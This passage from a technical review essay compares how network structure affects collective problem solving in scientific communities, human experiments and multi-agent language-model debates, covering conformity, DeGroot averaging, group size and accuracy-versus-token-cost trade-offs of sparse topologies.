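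Two further models change what agents can do with each other's work, and in both, more communication helps. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) lets agents combine their perspectives to reach solutions they could not have found alone. Groups that only copied often did worse than people working independently, and sparse networks worked better for them. Groups that mainly collaborated did best when highly connected. The paper also simulated groups that collaborated first and then copied, over ten rounds in total. When they collaborated for at least one round, the complete network beat a simple line of agents on both the best and the average solution.

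Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?*, dropped the assumption that everyone scores a solution the same way. For example, one climate scientist may want precise regional predictions and another a model that is easy to run, so they rank the same models differently. Communities with diverse standards gained substantially when members shared every approach they had explored, including those they had rejected, because an approach that one agent rejected could suit another. Members are also less likely to all copy the same solution when they disagree about which is best.

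### Experiments with people

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, turned landscape search into a guessing game. Participants typed in numbers, received scores and saw their neighbours' scores. They had 15 rounds to find the number with the highest score, without knowing the function that produced the scores. Pérez Velilla and colleagues report that complete networks did best when the function had only one peak. When it had several, small-world networks, in which most links are local and a few reach across the group, did better. In one case, a good answer was easy to find and the best one was hard to find. Participants in the complete network quickly settled on the good answer and stayed there, while those in a lattice were eventually more reliable.

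Derex and Boyd (2016) found a larger gap in a game where players combine ingredients into a medicine. A successful recipe becomes an ingredient for later ones, so early discoveries determine which later ones players can make. More than half of the partially connected groups escaped the path set by their first successes, but no fully connected group did. This game suits sparse networks especially well because separate groups can follow different lines of invention and combine them later.

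In Mason and Watts (2012), by contrast, people searched a complex landscape in eight different networks, and the networks that spread information fastest produced the best results. Zollman's 2025 survey lists this among the experiments in which limiting information helped, but Barkoczi and Galesic's account of it suggests the opposite. Pérez Velilla and colleagues describe the winning networks as fully connected, which also seems wrong. Each participant apparently saw the solutions of three others in every network, so the experiment provides evidence about the effect of path length, which determines how quickly a solution can travel, but little about the effect of density.

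People did better in the networks where Lazer and Friedman's agents did worse, and Barkoczi and Galesic showed that changing the copying rule alone could reverse the result. They simulated 100 agents for 200 steps in ten networks, including the eight from Mason and Watts, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. In the main comparison, each agent looked at the solutions of three others. Under one rule it considered the best of the three, and under the other the most common. It adopted that solution only if the solution scored higher than its own, and otherwise tried changing one digit of its own. Barkoczi and Galesic call the second rule "conformity", but these agents never give up a better solution just because others hold a different one.

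Solutions spread much faster under the "best" rule than under the majority rule. Suppose 10 of the 100 agents in a complete network hold the best solution so far. An agent that looks at three others at random has about a 28 percent chance of seeing it at least once, which is enough under the "best" rule, but only about a 3 percent chance of seeing it at least twice, which the majority rule requires. An early favourite therefore takes over quickly under the "best" rule. Under the majority rule it spreads slowly until several agents have it, and the rest go on exploring.

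On the complex landscape, agents using the "best" rule did better in slow networks, as Lazer and Friedman had found, and agents using the majority rule did better in fast ones, as Mason and Watts had found. Slow networks make up for the hasty copying of the "best" rule, and fast ones for the cautious copying of the majority rule. The majority rule beat the "best" rule in every network. In the complete network, agents under both rules got better final results by looking at three others than by looking at nine. A group can apparently get some of the benefit of sparsity by keeping all its links but having each member check only a few at a time.

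Barkoczi and Galesic don't know which rule the participants in 2012 used. Their best evidence is that people were disproportionately likely to copy a solution when two or three of their neighbours had it. But people in the fast networks also explored more than people in the slow ones, which suggests another explanation. According to Pérez Velilla and colleagues, Shore and colleagues (2015) found that players kept track of what their neighbours were doing and avoided exploring the same solutions again. People who do this can use a dense network to divide up the search, which Lazer and Friedman's agents couldn't do because they could only copy.

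Slow networks again did better in a more realistic test. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which teams of data scientists looked for better solutions to statistical modelling problems. They randomly assigned participants to a fast or a slow network and compared the competitions in pairs, with one network of each kind working on the same problem. In all eight pairs, the slow network's average solution and best solution were both better. If the type of network made no difference, this would happen by chance only once in 256 times. Participants adopted only solutions that scored better than their own, so the result applies most directly to problems where a reliable score is available.

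Breaks in communication can have some of the same effects as missing links. Earlier research found that when people influence each other while solving a complex problem, the group's average solution improves but its best solution gets worse. In the experiment reported in *Collective intelligence is improved by intermittent breaks in interaction* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018), intermittent influence improved the average and kept the best solution at a high level. Letting people store solutions for quick recall had much the same effect as constant influence, perhaps because going back to an old answer is as easy as copying someone else's.

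In all of these experiments, people could search for new solutions. Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson (2015) instead had people make estimates and then revise them after seeing those of others, with no new information from outside. According to Zollman, a small-world network produced smaller individual and group errors than the complete network in one of their experiments. Models in which people simply average their neighbours' opinions predict that the complete network should be among the best. This single result suggests that sparsity can sometimes help even when a group only pools what it already knows. Abandoned testing can't explain it, because people had nothing to test.

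An older study suggests that not every such result shows a benefit of diversity. Guetzkow and Simon (1955) gave groups of five people cards with symbols and asked them to find the one symbol they all shared. Pérez Velilla and colleagues note that the groups with the fewest channels did best. But that task has one answer, which the group can find by comparing cards, and there are no rival hypotheses that need more time. Fewer channels may just have made the work easier to organise.

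### Diversity and sparsity are separate claims

Pérez Velilla and colleagues base their general claim about transient diversity on bandit models, NK landscapes, and models of firm learning and biological evolution, among others. In one model of firms, for example, organizations learned more when new members were slower to adopt the organization's beliefs. The agreement between such different models is good evidence that the mechanism is real, although they all assume that members have the same goals.

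The case for sparse networks is weaker. In response to Mason and Watts, Pérez Velilla and colleagues argue that people in the well-connected groups kept a variety of strategies anyway. This preserves the principle about diversity, but it means a group may not need a sparse network to stay diverse. It also makes the principle harder to test, because success in a dense network can always be attributed to some other source of diversity. A fair test would have to measure how long rival solutions last and check whether that predicts the final result. Pérez Velilla and colleagues also accept that the mechanisms' effects don't simply add together, and that fast networks may be preferable when something else already keeps the group diverse.

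Several of the alternatives seem more practical than cutting links. Critics consider limiting communication impractical, and Wu regards the "better" rule as a plausible substitute and suggests that funding agencies always reserve some money for exploratory work. Distrust between subgroups also prolongs disagreement, but it is dangerous. A little distrust helps in some simulations that Pérez Velilla and colleagues review, but a lot leads groups to ignore useful evidence and can split them into permanent camps.

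Zollman now says there is no simple relationship between network structure and belief. He thinks variety is valuable in hard search problems, but whether it is worth the delay depends on the details. When members of a group only pool opinions and differ in reliability, the most reliable should have the most links.

The table sets out the conditions that favour each kind of network. Only the first has much direct support from experiments with people.

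| What varies | Fewer or slower links tend to help when | More or faster links tend to help, or do no harm, when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty | options are nearly equal, or there are many local peaks | one option is clearly better, or there is a single peak |
| Group and data | the group is small and gets little data per round | the group is large or gets plenty of data |
| Time | agreement can wait | there is a deadline (in large groups, intermediate density is often best) |
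| Exploration | agents try only what looks best | agents are stubborn or keep trying other options |
| Copying | agents copy the best solution they see | agents copy cautiously, or combine their ideas |
| Messages | agents repeat opinions without new support | agents share only new and nearly certain findings |
| Honesty | members report honestly | some members push a fixed view |
| Standards | members agree on what counts as better | members judge solutions by different standards |

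## Does a debate among language models work like a scientific community?

Debating language models differ from Zollman's scientists in where their evidence comes from, how much they disagree at the start and how they revise their conclusions. The source of the evidence matters most, because in a debate on a fixed question the group loses no evidence when it drops an answer, so Zollman's trap does not arise. The egg problem stays in every agent's prompt, so even if all six agents settle on 26, any of them can reread the problem in the next round and subtract the muffins.

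Language models do sometimes recover this way. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o answer exam questions and then answer again without seeing one another's responses. On questions where the copies had disagreed, the second attempt corrected 727 wrong answers and changed 452 right answers to wrong ones. Zollman's agents can't recover by thinking again, because they need more data.

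Conformity can still spread errors through a debate, since each agent that switches to a popular wrong answer adds to the pressure on the agents that read its next message. A sparse network might still help by slowing this spread, but that would be a different reason from Zollman's. Whether it helps depends on how models react to each other's answers, which researchers have to measure.

### Tasks that bring the trap back

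The trap returns when agents' opinions decide what evidence they gather. Suppose four agents want to know which of two recipes trains a small model better. Each training run takes hours, and its score depends partly on luck. If the better recipe scores poorly in two runs and all four agents read the results, they may all switch to the other recipe and never run the better one again. This evidence is choice-dependent, because the group gets results only for the options it tries. The evidence in the egg problem is fixed, meaning it stays the same whatever the group believes.

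When models use tools, the evidence they get may or may not depend on what the group already believes. A calculator returns the same product whichever answer the group favours. The results of a web search depend on the query, so a group that is sure a claim is a myth may never open the study that supports it. If experiments are noisy and agents can run only a few, unlucky results can also lead the group to abandon a correct hypothesis and stop testing it, as in a scientific community. A long search for a proof or a program may produce no misleading results, since a check either passes or fails. But the group still makes no progress on an approach that nobody pursues, as on a rugged landscape where every agent has copied the same solution.

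Evidence can also be fixed but scattered, for example when each agent has read a different document. The group can't lose evidence when agents change their opinions, but a vital fact may never reach the agents that need it. Each missing link between agents makes that more likely.

### How much copies of a model disagree at the start

Zollman's agents start with random credences, so a group of six all start on the same side of one half only about 3 percent of the time. Copies of one language model agree far more often. In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, all five copies gave the same first answer to 3,852 of 4,900 questions, or 79 percent. On those questions, each copy would have received only the answer it had already given, so no choice of network could have prolonged a disagreement.

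Mixing different models gives agents more to disagree about. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) connected 48 agents in a network and had them judge 20 statements about which drugs treat which conditions. In each of ten rounds, every agent read how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, and then judged the statement again. When all the agents used the same model and prompt, they necessarily began in full agreement. Varying the job title in the prompt, such as physician or mathematician, made little difference, and 65 percent of runs still began in full agreement.

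The researchers then mixed in versions of the model with extra training in fields such as medicine and chemistry. The most common verdict now started with only 70 percent support on average. Its support rose by 19 percentage points in networks with random links and by 17 in small-world networks, so the type of network made little difference compared with the mix of models. The study measured agreement, not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the extra diversity improved the verdicts. But links can only preserve disagreement that already exists, and there may be very little of it among identical copies of a model.

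### DeGroot averaging

Zollman's agents learn from data by Bayes' rule. The standard model for agents that only exchange opinions is DeGroot averaging, in which every agent replaces its opinion each round with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions from the previous round.

Suppose A, B and C have credences of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 in some claim. They form a chain, so B sees both of the others, while A and C see only B. Each averages its own credence with those it sees. After one round, A is at (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6, B is at (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5, and C is still at 0.3.

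| | A | B | C | Gap between A and C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Round 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Round 2 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Round 3 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.075 |
| In the long run | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The final figure is a weighted average of the starting opinions. B has more neighbours, so its opinion gets a weight of 3/7 and the others get 2/7 each:

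0.9 × 2/7 + 0.3 × 3/7 + 0.3 × 2/7 ≈ 0.47.

If B had started at 0.9 and the others at 0.3, all three in the chain would have ended at about 0.56. In a complete network, they would have reached 0.5 after one round, whichever of them started at 0.9.

In the chain, the gap between A and C halves every round. In general, disagreement ends up shrinking each round by a factor |λ₂|, the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. Applying that table to the opinions performs one round of averaging, and an eigenvalue is the factor by which this stretches or shrinks a particular pattern of opinions. The largest eigenvalue is 1 and belongs to full agreement, which averaging leaves unchanged. The time it takes for disagreement to halve is therefore about

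ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds.

The chain has |λ₂| = 1/2, so its halving time is one round. The complete network with equal weights has |λ₂| = 0, so its models agree after one round. Sparser networks usually have |λ₂| closer to 1.

If language models behaved like this, a group's opinions would never leave the range they started in. The starting opinions and the weights would determine the outcome, and sparser networks would usually take longer to reach it. The truth of the claim would affect the outcome only through the agents' starting opinions.

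### How real models depart from averaging

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested averaging on eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each test measured a model's reaction to one message. The prompt made it look as if the model had already stated its confidence in a claim, for example 35 percent. It then gave another participant's estimate, such as 80 percent, and asked for an updated figure. Dhayalkar computed the average of all possible two-digit answers, weighted by their probabilities, instead of sampling one answer. The tests combined seven starting figures, seven peer figures, four wordings and 45 claims. With control prompts that mentioned no peer, this came to 9,135 measurements per model and 73,080 in all.

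If a model moves from 35 to 50 after reading a peer's figure of 80, it has moved 15 of the 45 points between them, so the peer's weight is 1/3. Averaging requires this weight to lie between 0 and 1. When the two figures were at least 30 points apart, 5 to 24 percent of updates, depending on the model, had a negative weight, meaning the model moved away from its peer.

Between 22 and 68 percent of all updates landed outside the range between the two figures. Many of these were probably not reactions to the peer, because the models also changed their figures when the prompt only asked them to reconsider. If we count only the updates that went against this drift, the share falls to between 4 and 38 percent, and to at most 13 percent in the four models with 7 billion parameters or more. Dhayalkar's count of negative weights does not correct for this drift, so it may overstate how often models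 react to a peer by moving away from it.

Drift matters more than these odd individual moves, because it accumulates. When two averaging agents read each other's opinions and give them equal weight, their mean stays where it was. Suppose instead that each round raises a group's mean credence by a small amount *b*. If it starts at *m*(0), after *T* rounds it is

*m*(*T*) = min(1, *m*(0) + *Tb*).

With *b* = 0.02, a group that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.9 after 30 rounds, and one that starts at 0.7 reaches 1 after 15. The starting opinions affect only how long the group takes to reach 1. In real models the drift depends on the claim and on the current opinions, so the formula is a simplification.

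The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, raised the mean by about 0.25 per exchange on false claims and 0.23 on true ones, so this drift can't be a response to evidence. Llama-3.1-8B drifted toward the correct answer, up by 0.19 on true claims and down by 0.09 on false ones, presumably because it already had the relevant knowledge.

Dhayalkar also ran groups of 12 real agents for eight rounds in complete, ring, star and small-world networks. Changing the network moved a model's final credence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B finished at 0.73 and groups of Llama-3.1-8B at 0.14. Dhayalkar then simulated 10,000 agents using the reactions measured in the models, and connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in the final average. In one model, however, replacing a neutral message with a confident, hedged or wordy one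 that gave the same percentage could change the final average by as much as 0.85.

The paper's title is an overstatement, though. Each agent read one neighbour's figure per round, even in the complete network. The experiment therefore varied whom an agent could hear from, whereas Li and colleagues varied how many answers an agent read at once. The group runs used only two false claims: that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that humans use 10 percent of their brains. The models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, as Dhayalkar acknowledges.

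The messages are a more serious limitation. They gave a percentage with no argument, and the agents replied with only a number, so an agent could not find its mistake by reading another's working, as B can in the egg problem. Arguments change how models react, though not always for the better. In one of Hao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer in 64 percent of cases when it saw only the answer, and in 87 percent when a plausible wrong argument came with it. The researchers picked cases where the model seemed easy to mislead, so these rates are higher than they would be in an ordinary debate.

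Dhayalkar's simulations also included stubborn agents. When a tenth of the agents kept a fixed credence of 0.95, the share of Qwen2.5-3B groups that reached agreement fell from 91 to 17 percent, but the average credence moved by at most 0.15 in any model. Stubbornness helped Zollman's scientists because evidence kept accumulating while they disagreed. No new evidence arrives in Dhayalkar's simulations, so a longer disagreement gives the group no new reason to prefer one answer.

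### Does the network set only the pace?

Agents that write in full sentences show a similar split between speed and outcome. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The agents started out for, against or neutral on the topic, and another model scored the opinion in each message. Disagreement shrank roughly exponentially, and the time it took to halve closely matched the DeGroot formula, which gives, for example, 6.6 rounds at |λ₂| = 0.9.

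The same theory correctly predicted whether a group would end up for, neutral or against only 32 percent of the time, about as good as a random guess. The topic affected the outcome much more than the starting opinions did. Groups discussing Bitcoin drifted towards opposing it even when most agents began in favour, and groups discussing veganism drifted towards supporting it.

The close match on speed is partly due to the prompts, in which the researchers told each agent how much weight to give its own earlier opinion and its neighbours'. When they left these weights out in other runs, the final spread of opinions was about twice as large, 0.165 instead of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test of halving times used agents whose prompts included the weights, so agents without them may follow the formula less well. Still, better-connected groups agreed faster, as one would expect from any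 agents that respond to each other.

Together with Dhayalkar's results, this suggests that connectivity determines how long agents disagree but not what answer they reach. If that were generally true, the Zollman effect could not carry over to debate, because that effect depends on longer disagreement changing the final answer. But in both studies, all the agents in a group ran on the same model and had access to the same information, so no position in the network gave the group anything it would otherwise have lacked.

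Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, instead divided the evidence among the agents. In one of their problems, a team must flee a chemical spill, and every agent knows that Maple Lodge is an official safe site. Only one agent knows that floods have washed out the road there. Another knows that the toxic cloud is drifting towards Pine Retreat, and a third knows that Cedar Station has a working radio. The right answer, Cedar Station, becomes clear only when an agent combines these facts.

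A setting in the researchers' program controls how many other agents' messages go into each prompt. At the narrowest setting, the agents read little except the messages of one central agent, which the researchers had fixed on a wrong answer, and accuracy over a range of such problems was about 9 percent. At the widest setting, where agents read nearly everyone's messages, accuracy was 73 percent.

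The harm came from the combination of narrow reading and a bad source. In groups of eight at the narrowest setting, accuracy was 8 percent with the wrong agent at the centre and 58 percent when that agent answered normally. When the wrong agent stayed but no source could take up more than a limited share of the group's reading, accuracy was 67 percent. This result is closer to the danger of Bala and Goyal's Royal Family than to evidence for or against sparse networks. A ring also limits how much each agent reads, but no agent in it is read by all the others.

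The position of stronger agents can matter too. Liu and colleagues placed two agents running a 7-billion-parameter model among agents running a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model. They gave the group a colouring task, in which each agent must choose a colour that none of its neighbours has. With 50 agents, putting the two stronger ones in the best-connected positions left 10.6 fewer clashes than putting them at the edge. The advantage was smaller or absent in networks without strong hubs.

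In an ordinary debate, where every agent had the whole question, reading more widely had a much weaker effect. Even with a wrong agent at the hub, accuracy rose only from 30 to 37 percent. Without the wrong agent, it fell from 35 to about 31 percent. Either change could be due to chance, since there were only 40 questions and five repetitions. Connectivity had large effects only when the evidence was scattered or the agents differed in ability.

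Links between like-minded agents can also change the outcome of debates on questions without a right answer. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents debate in pairs whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every part. Half of the agents began strongly in favour and half strongly against. Groups running on a small Llama model moved quickly towards the side in favour when most links crossed between the camps, but several opinions survived to the end when links ran only within each camp.

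Agents running a small Gemma model stayed evenly split in every network until Cau and colleagues added the neighbours' opinions to the prompts. With the opinions added, a minority of ten agents won over much of the group if every link crossed between the camps. If some links ran within the camps, the majority kept close to 90 percent of the agents. The study used only one network for each setting, so some of these differences may come from the particular networks. It also stopped after 100 rounds, and some divided groups might have agreed later.

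For identical copies that all have the same evidence, it is therefore reasonable to guess at first that the network affects how fast a debate settles but not its outcome, as long as the network has no dominant hub and doesn't keep opposing camps apart. The guess fails when the links determine which facts, or whose errors, reach an agent. Even for identical copies, the evidence comes mostly from small models and from debates about opinions, so the guess needs testing on problems where agents can check each other's reasoning.

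### How much answer-changing is conformity?

An agent may change its answer during a debate because it conformed, noticed its own mistake, or sampled different tokens the second time. Hao and colleagues separated these causes by having every agent answer again under different conditions, each time starting from the same first answer. The table shows the results. The first two columns of figures cover 1,040 questions on which the five copies disagreed, and the last covers all 4,900.

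| What the agent saw before its second answer | Answers changed | Accuracy of single agents | Accuracy of the majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answers, for comparison | – | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Only its own first response | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| The other agents' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Their answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

More than a third of the answers changed without influence from other agents. Of the changes agents made after seeing the others' answers, 55 percent came from agents that also changed their answers when they reconsidered alone. A researcher who counted every change during a debate as conformity would therefore greatly overestimate it.

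To get a cleaner measure, Hao and colleagues counted only the 3,277 cases in which an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of these, or 29 percent, the agent adopted another agent's answer after seeing answers without reasons. This figure is probably still somewhat too high, because each agent reconsidered alone only once and some would have changed on a second attempt. In a separate check on 198 science questions, repeated identical requests gave different answers in 22 percent of comparisons. Agents also changed more of their earlier answers when the prompt told them to reconsider (about 17 percent) than when it told them to answer again (about 9 percent).

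Conformity did not always do harm. Of the 960 switches, 349 went from a wrong answer to the right one, 295 from the right answer to a wrong one, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. In another 487 cases, an agent switched only after it had seen the others' reasoning. These switches were no better, with 146 leading to the right answer and 166 leading away from it.

Compared with letting the agents reconsider alone, full debate turned 107 majority votes from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong, so it produced no net gain, and it used 57 percent more tokens. This fits earlier work, cited by Hao and colleagues, which found that a vote on the first answers explains much of the gain that people credit to debate.

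The agents' accuracy depended strongly on how many of their peers had the right answer. In a controlled test, Hao and colleagues chose the answers that each agent saw from four others. When none of the four was right, the agents' accuracy was 5.6 percent. It was 14 percent with one right answer, 61 percent with two and 89 percent with three. An agent is therefore unlikely to adopt one peer's right answer when the other three agree on a wrong one, and a sparse network might protect the right answer in that case. But among agents that began with a wrong answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone, about half had no peer with the right answer, so they could not have seen it however the five copies were linked.

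Making agents more independent also prevents some helpful switches. When Hao and colleagues prompted agents to be more independent in the fifth of cases where a switch was most likely, harmful and helpful switches both became less common, and accuracy did not detectably improve. Removing links probably involves the same trade-off, unless something in the debate helps agents tell good answers from bad ones.

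These results come from identical copies that saw each other's answers only once, so errors had no time to spread from agent to agent. Models also vary a lot in how often they change their answers when they reconsider alone. On the same exam, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed about 12 percent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent.

### What happens in larger groups

A larger scientific community collects more data, which is why Rosenstock and colleagues' complete networks of 100 agents nearly always found the truth, even though every agent was linked to every other. Adding more copies of a language model to a debate on a fixed question provides no new data, but it does provide more samples of the model's tendencies.

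*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies those tendencies in a naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five encounters. Neither word is correct, so any regular preference in the outcome must come from the models and their interaction.

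In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, but it could also reverse that preference or create one where there was none. When acting alone, the four models that Flint and colleagues tested had nearly identical tendencies for the words "her" and "his", but groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his" while groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her". A designer may therefore learn little about what a group will do by testing a single copy.

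The outcome became more predictable as the groups grew. For one pair of words, GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word in 60 percent of runs in groups of three, 72 percent in groups of 10, 98 percent in groups of 100 and nearly 100 percent in groups of 1,000. The researchers simulated these groups from the models' measured probabilities because running so many live agents would have cost too much. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

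In a small group playing the naming game, a few early choices can lead everyone to settle on either word. In a large group, these chance effects average out, and the group settles on the word the models already tend to favor. Size also removes luck from Zollman's communities, but there the outcome depends on the evidence. If debate on a fixed question works more like the naming game, adding identical agents will make the group's answers more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

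It is uncertain how far that comparison holds, because agents in the naming game have no facts to argue about. Flint and colleagues also let any agent meet any other, so their experiment doesn't show whether a sparse network would keep a large group undecided for longer. They tested only groups of identical copies of a model, and they expect groups of different models to behave in more varied ways.

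## Does sparser communication make debate among language models more accurate?

Debate with fewer links takes much less computation, but so far it has not reliably produced more accurate answers. In most tests, a sparse debate scores within two or three percentage points of a fully connected one, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Methods that choose new links each round based on the agents' current beliefs have shown larger gains, but the evidence for them is mixed.

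### The 2024 density experiment

Li and colleagues compared four six-agent networks, from the complete network down to the cycle. Most of their tests used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on 100 questions each. Tests with Mistral 7B, a small open model, used 500 questions each. The reasoning questions came from a single algebra sub-task of MATH, a set of competition problems; GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems like the egg question; and MathVista, which combines mathematics with images. In the remaining tests, the agents predicted which of two chatbot dialogues people had judged more helpful or more harmless. The table gives accuracy in percent at each density.

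| Test and model | 1 (complete) | 4/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 (cycle) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, GPT-3.5 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 84.5 | 83.5 | 86.5 | 84.5 |
| MathVista, GPT-4o | 58.2 | 57.8 | 55.4 | 59.4 |
| Helpfulness, GPT-3.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| Helpfulness, Mistral 7B | 65.5 | 65.6 | 64.6 | 66.6 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-3.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.5 |
| Harmlessness, Mistral 7B | 60.7 | 62.2 | 60.4 | 61.7 |
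| Average | 65.6 | 66.1 | 64.9 | 66.5 |

Removing links does not steadily raise accuracy. On MATH, accuracy was highest at a density of 4/5, but at 3/5 it was lower than with the complete network. On GSM8K, accuracy was highest at 3/5, and the cycle only matched the complete network. These differences in accuracy are also close in size to the reported errors, which range from 1.4 to 2.3 points on MATH and 0.5 to 1.5 points on GSM8K.

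The reduction in input tokens is much clearer. The cycle used 41.5 percent fewer than the complete network on MATH and 43.6 percent fewer on GSM8K. Each agent in the cycle reads 60 percent fewer answers, but its prompts still contain the question and instructions, so the total falls by less. These figures exclude output tokens. Every agent writes a full response each round in either network, and providers usually charge more for output than for input, so the total bill falls by a smaller percentage.

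The exact pattern of links seems to matter little. In one variant, each agent saw each of the others' answers with a fixed probability. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 83.5 and 84.5 percent at every density, and costs fell about as much as before.

### What can 100 questions establish?

The gap between 64.0 and 67.5 percent on MATH amounts to three or four of the 100 test questions. Li and colleagues reduced the noise by generating one set of first answers and starting every network from it, so no network started with better answers than another. Their reported errors therefore presumably measure how much repeated debates vary from the same starting point. They don't include the variation that comes from which questions were chosen for the test.

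A rough calculation shows how large that luck is. Suppose two networks get different results on 10 of the 100 questions. If neither network is really better, each of those 10 questions is like a coin toss, and the gap between the two scores will typically be about √10, or 3.2 points. More generally, if the networks differ on a share *d* of *N* questions, the typical gap from luck alone is

100 × √(*d*/*N*) points.

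With *d* at 10 percent, it would take about 2,000 questions to detect a true advantage of two points four times out of five.

Pooling the seven tests strengthens the evidence a little. The cycle scored higher than the complete network in six tests and tied in the other, with an average lead of one point. But the uncertainty in that average is also about one point, under the same assumption about *d*. The network with a density of 3/5 did worse than the complete network on average, which would be surprising if sparsity itself improved answers. The experiment is good evidence that a cycle loses little accuracy, but weak evidence that it gains any.

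### Why might fewer links help?

Li and colleagues suggest that an agent is more easily misled when it reads many wrong answers than when it reads a few. They gave an agent between two and five prepared answers and varied the share that were correct. Seeing more answers made the agent more likely to be right on easier questions, where most peers are right, and less likely on harder ones, where most peers are wrong. They tested only three questions, with 100 runs on each, so the results illustrate that this can happen but not how often it does.

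Suppose an agent adopts the majority view among the answers it reads. If each answer has a 40 percent chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35 percent of the time and a majority of five 32 percent. If each has a 60 percent chance, the figures are 65 and 68 percent. Reading fewer answers therefore raises accuracy on the harder question by as much as it lowers accuracy on the easier one. Under this rule, a sparse network is more accurate only on tests where the agents are usually wrong.

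This explanation has little to do with transient diversity. Removing links only weakens the pull of the majority, right or wrong.

Li and colleagues' other explanation is closer to transient diversity. They counted the rounds before all six agents gave the same answer and found that sparser networks tended to take longer. Once the agents agreed, they rarely changed their answer. The disagreement thus lasts longer and then ends, as transient diversity requires, but it is not clear that the agents use the extra rounds to test rival answers. Any copying process takes longer to produce agreement on a sparse network, even if it never improves an answer. A better test would count how many wrong answers the agents correct in the extra rounds and how many right ones they abandon. Li and colleagues acknowledge having no rigorous account of why sparsity should help.

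### Other comparisons with the complete network

Larger groups have more links to remove. In *Problem-Solving in Language Model Networks*, Regan, Gournail and Oka (2024) had 25 copies of GPT-3.5 answer 100 high-school mathematics questions over four rounds, and repeated the test three times. Networks with random links scored 68.2 percent and the complete network 67.7 percent, which is no real difference. Regan and colleagues report a 250-fold saving in tokens, but their own counts, 125,000 a round for the complete network and 28,600 for the random ones, give a saving of about 4.4-fold. These counts also imply that each agent in the random networks read about five others instead of 24.

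Unconnected agents did worst, at 63.9 percent. Each agent reread its own previous response every round and answered again. A vote on the first answers scored 50 percent, so unconnected agents gained about 14 points over the rounds, and links to other agents added only about four more. The first gain may be large partly because responses were limited to 200 tokens, which could have cut off some first attempts. By the final rounds, unconnected agents often gave an answer with no reasoning, so the links may have helped partly by keeping worked solutions in the prompts.

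Regan and colleagues also measured how far the agents agreed at the end. They used the Simpson index, the probability that two randomly chosen agents give the same answer:

λ = Σ *p*ᵢ²,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of agents giving answer *i*. If 20 of 25 agents choose A and 5 choose B, λ is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The average was 0.71 in the complete network and 0.63 in the random ones. Random links therefore left more disagreement without making the final vote noticeably better or worse. The disagreement was still useful as a warning. In the random networks, λ averaged 0.71 when the group was right and 0.46 when it was wrong.

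Sparse networks did slightly worse in a later experiment with the same family of models. Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, ran six copies of GPT-3.5 for up to three rounds on 300 questions from each of three tests. Average accuracy was 80.8 percent for the complete network, 78.8 for a ring and 78.9 for a network with random links. The ring passes on 40 percent as many answers as the complete network, but it used only 29 percent as many tokens. The two must therefore have differed in something besides the number of links, perhaps in the length of their messages, and that difference may also have affected accuracy.

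The widest comparison, in *PEAR* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), covers six models. Groups of five agents debated for five rounds on four tests, with 200 questions per test for open models and 100 for commercial ones. Averaged over all the detailed results, the complete network scored 69.0 percent, random sparse links 69.0 and the ring 67.9. These averages differ from the ones quoted in the paper's text. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the complete network beat the ring by 3.4 points. On competition mathematics, where scores were lowest, the ring did better by 1.6 points. This looks like the pattern that Li and colleagues proposed for easy and hard questions, but the two commercial models did not follow it.

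Sparser communication also doesn't seem to improve accuracy in groups that mix different models. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) reports that, with six agents drawn from three small open models, fixed sparse networks used fewer tokens but typically reduced accuracy.

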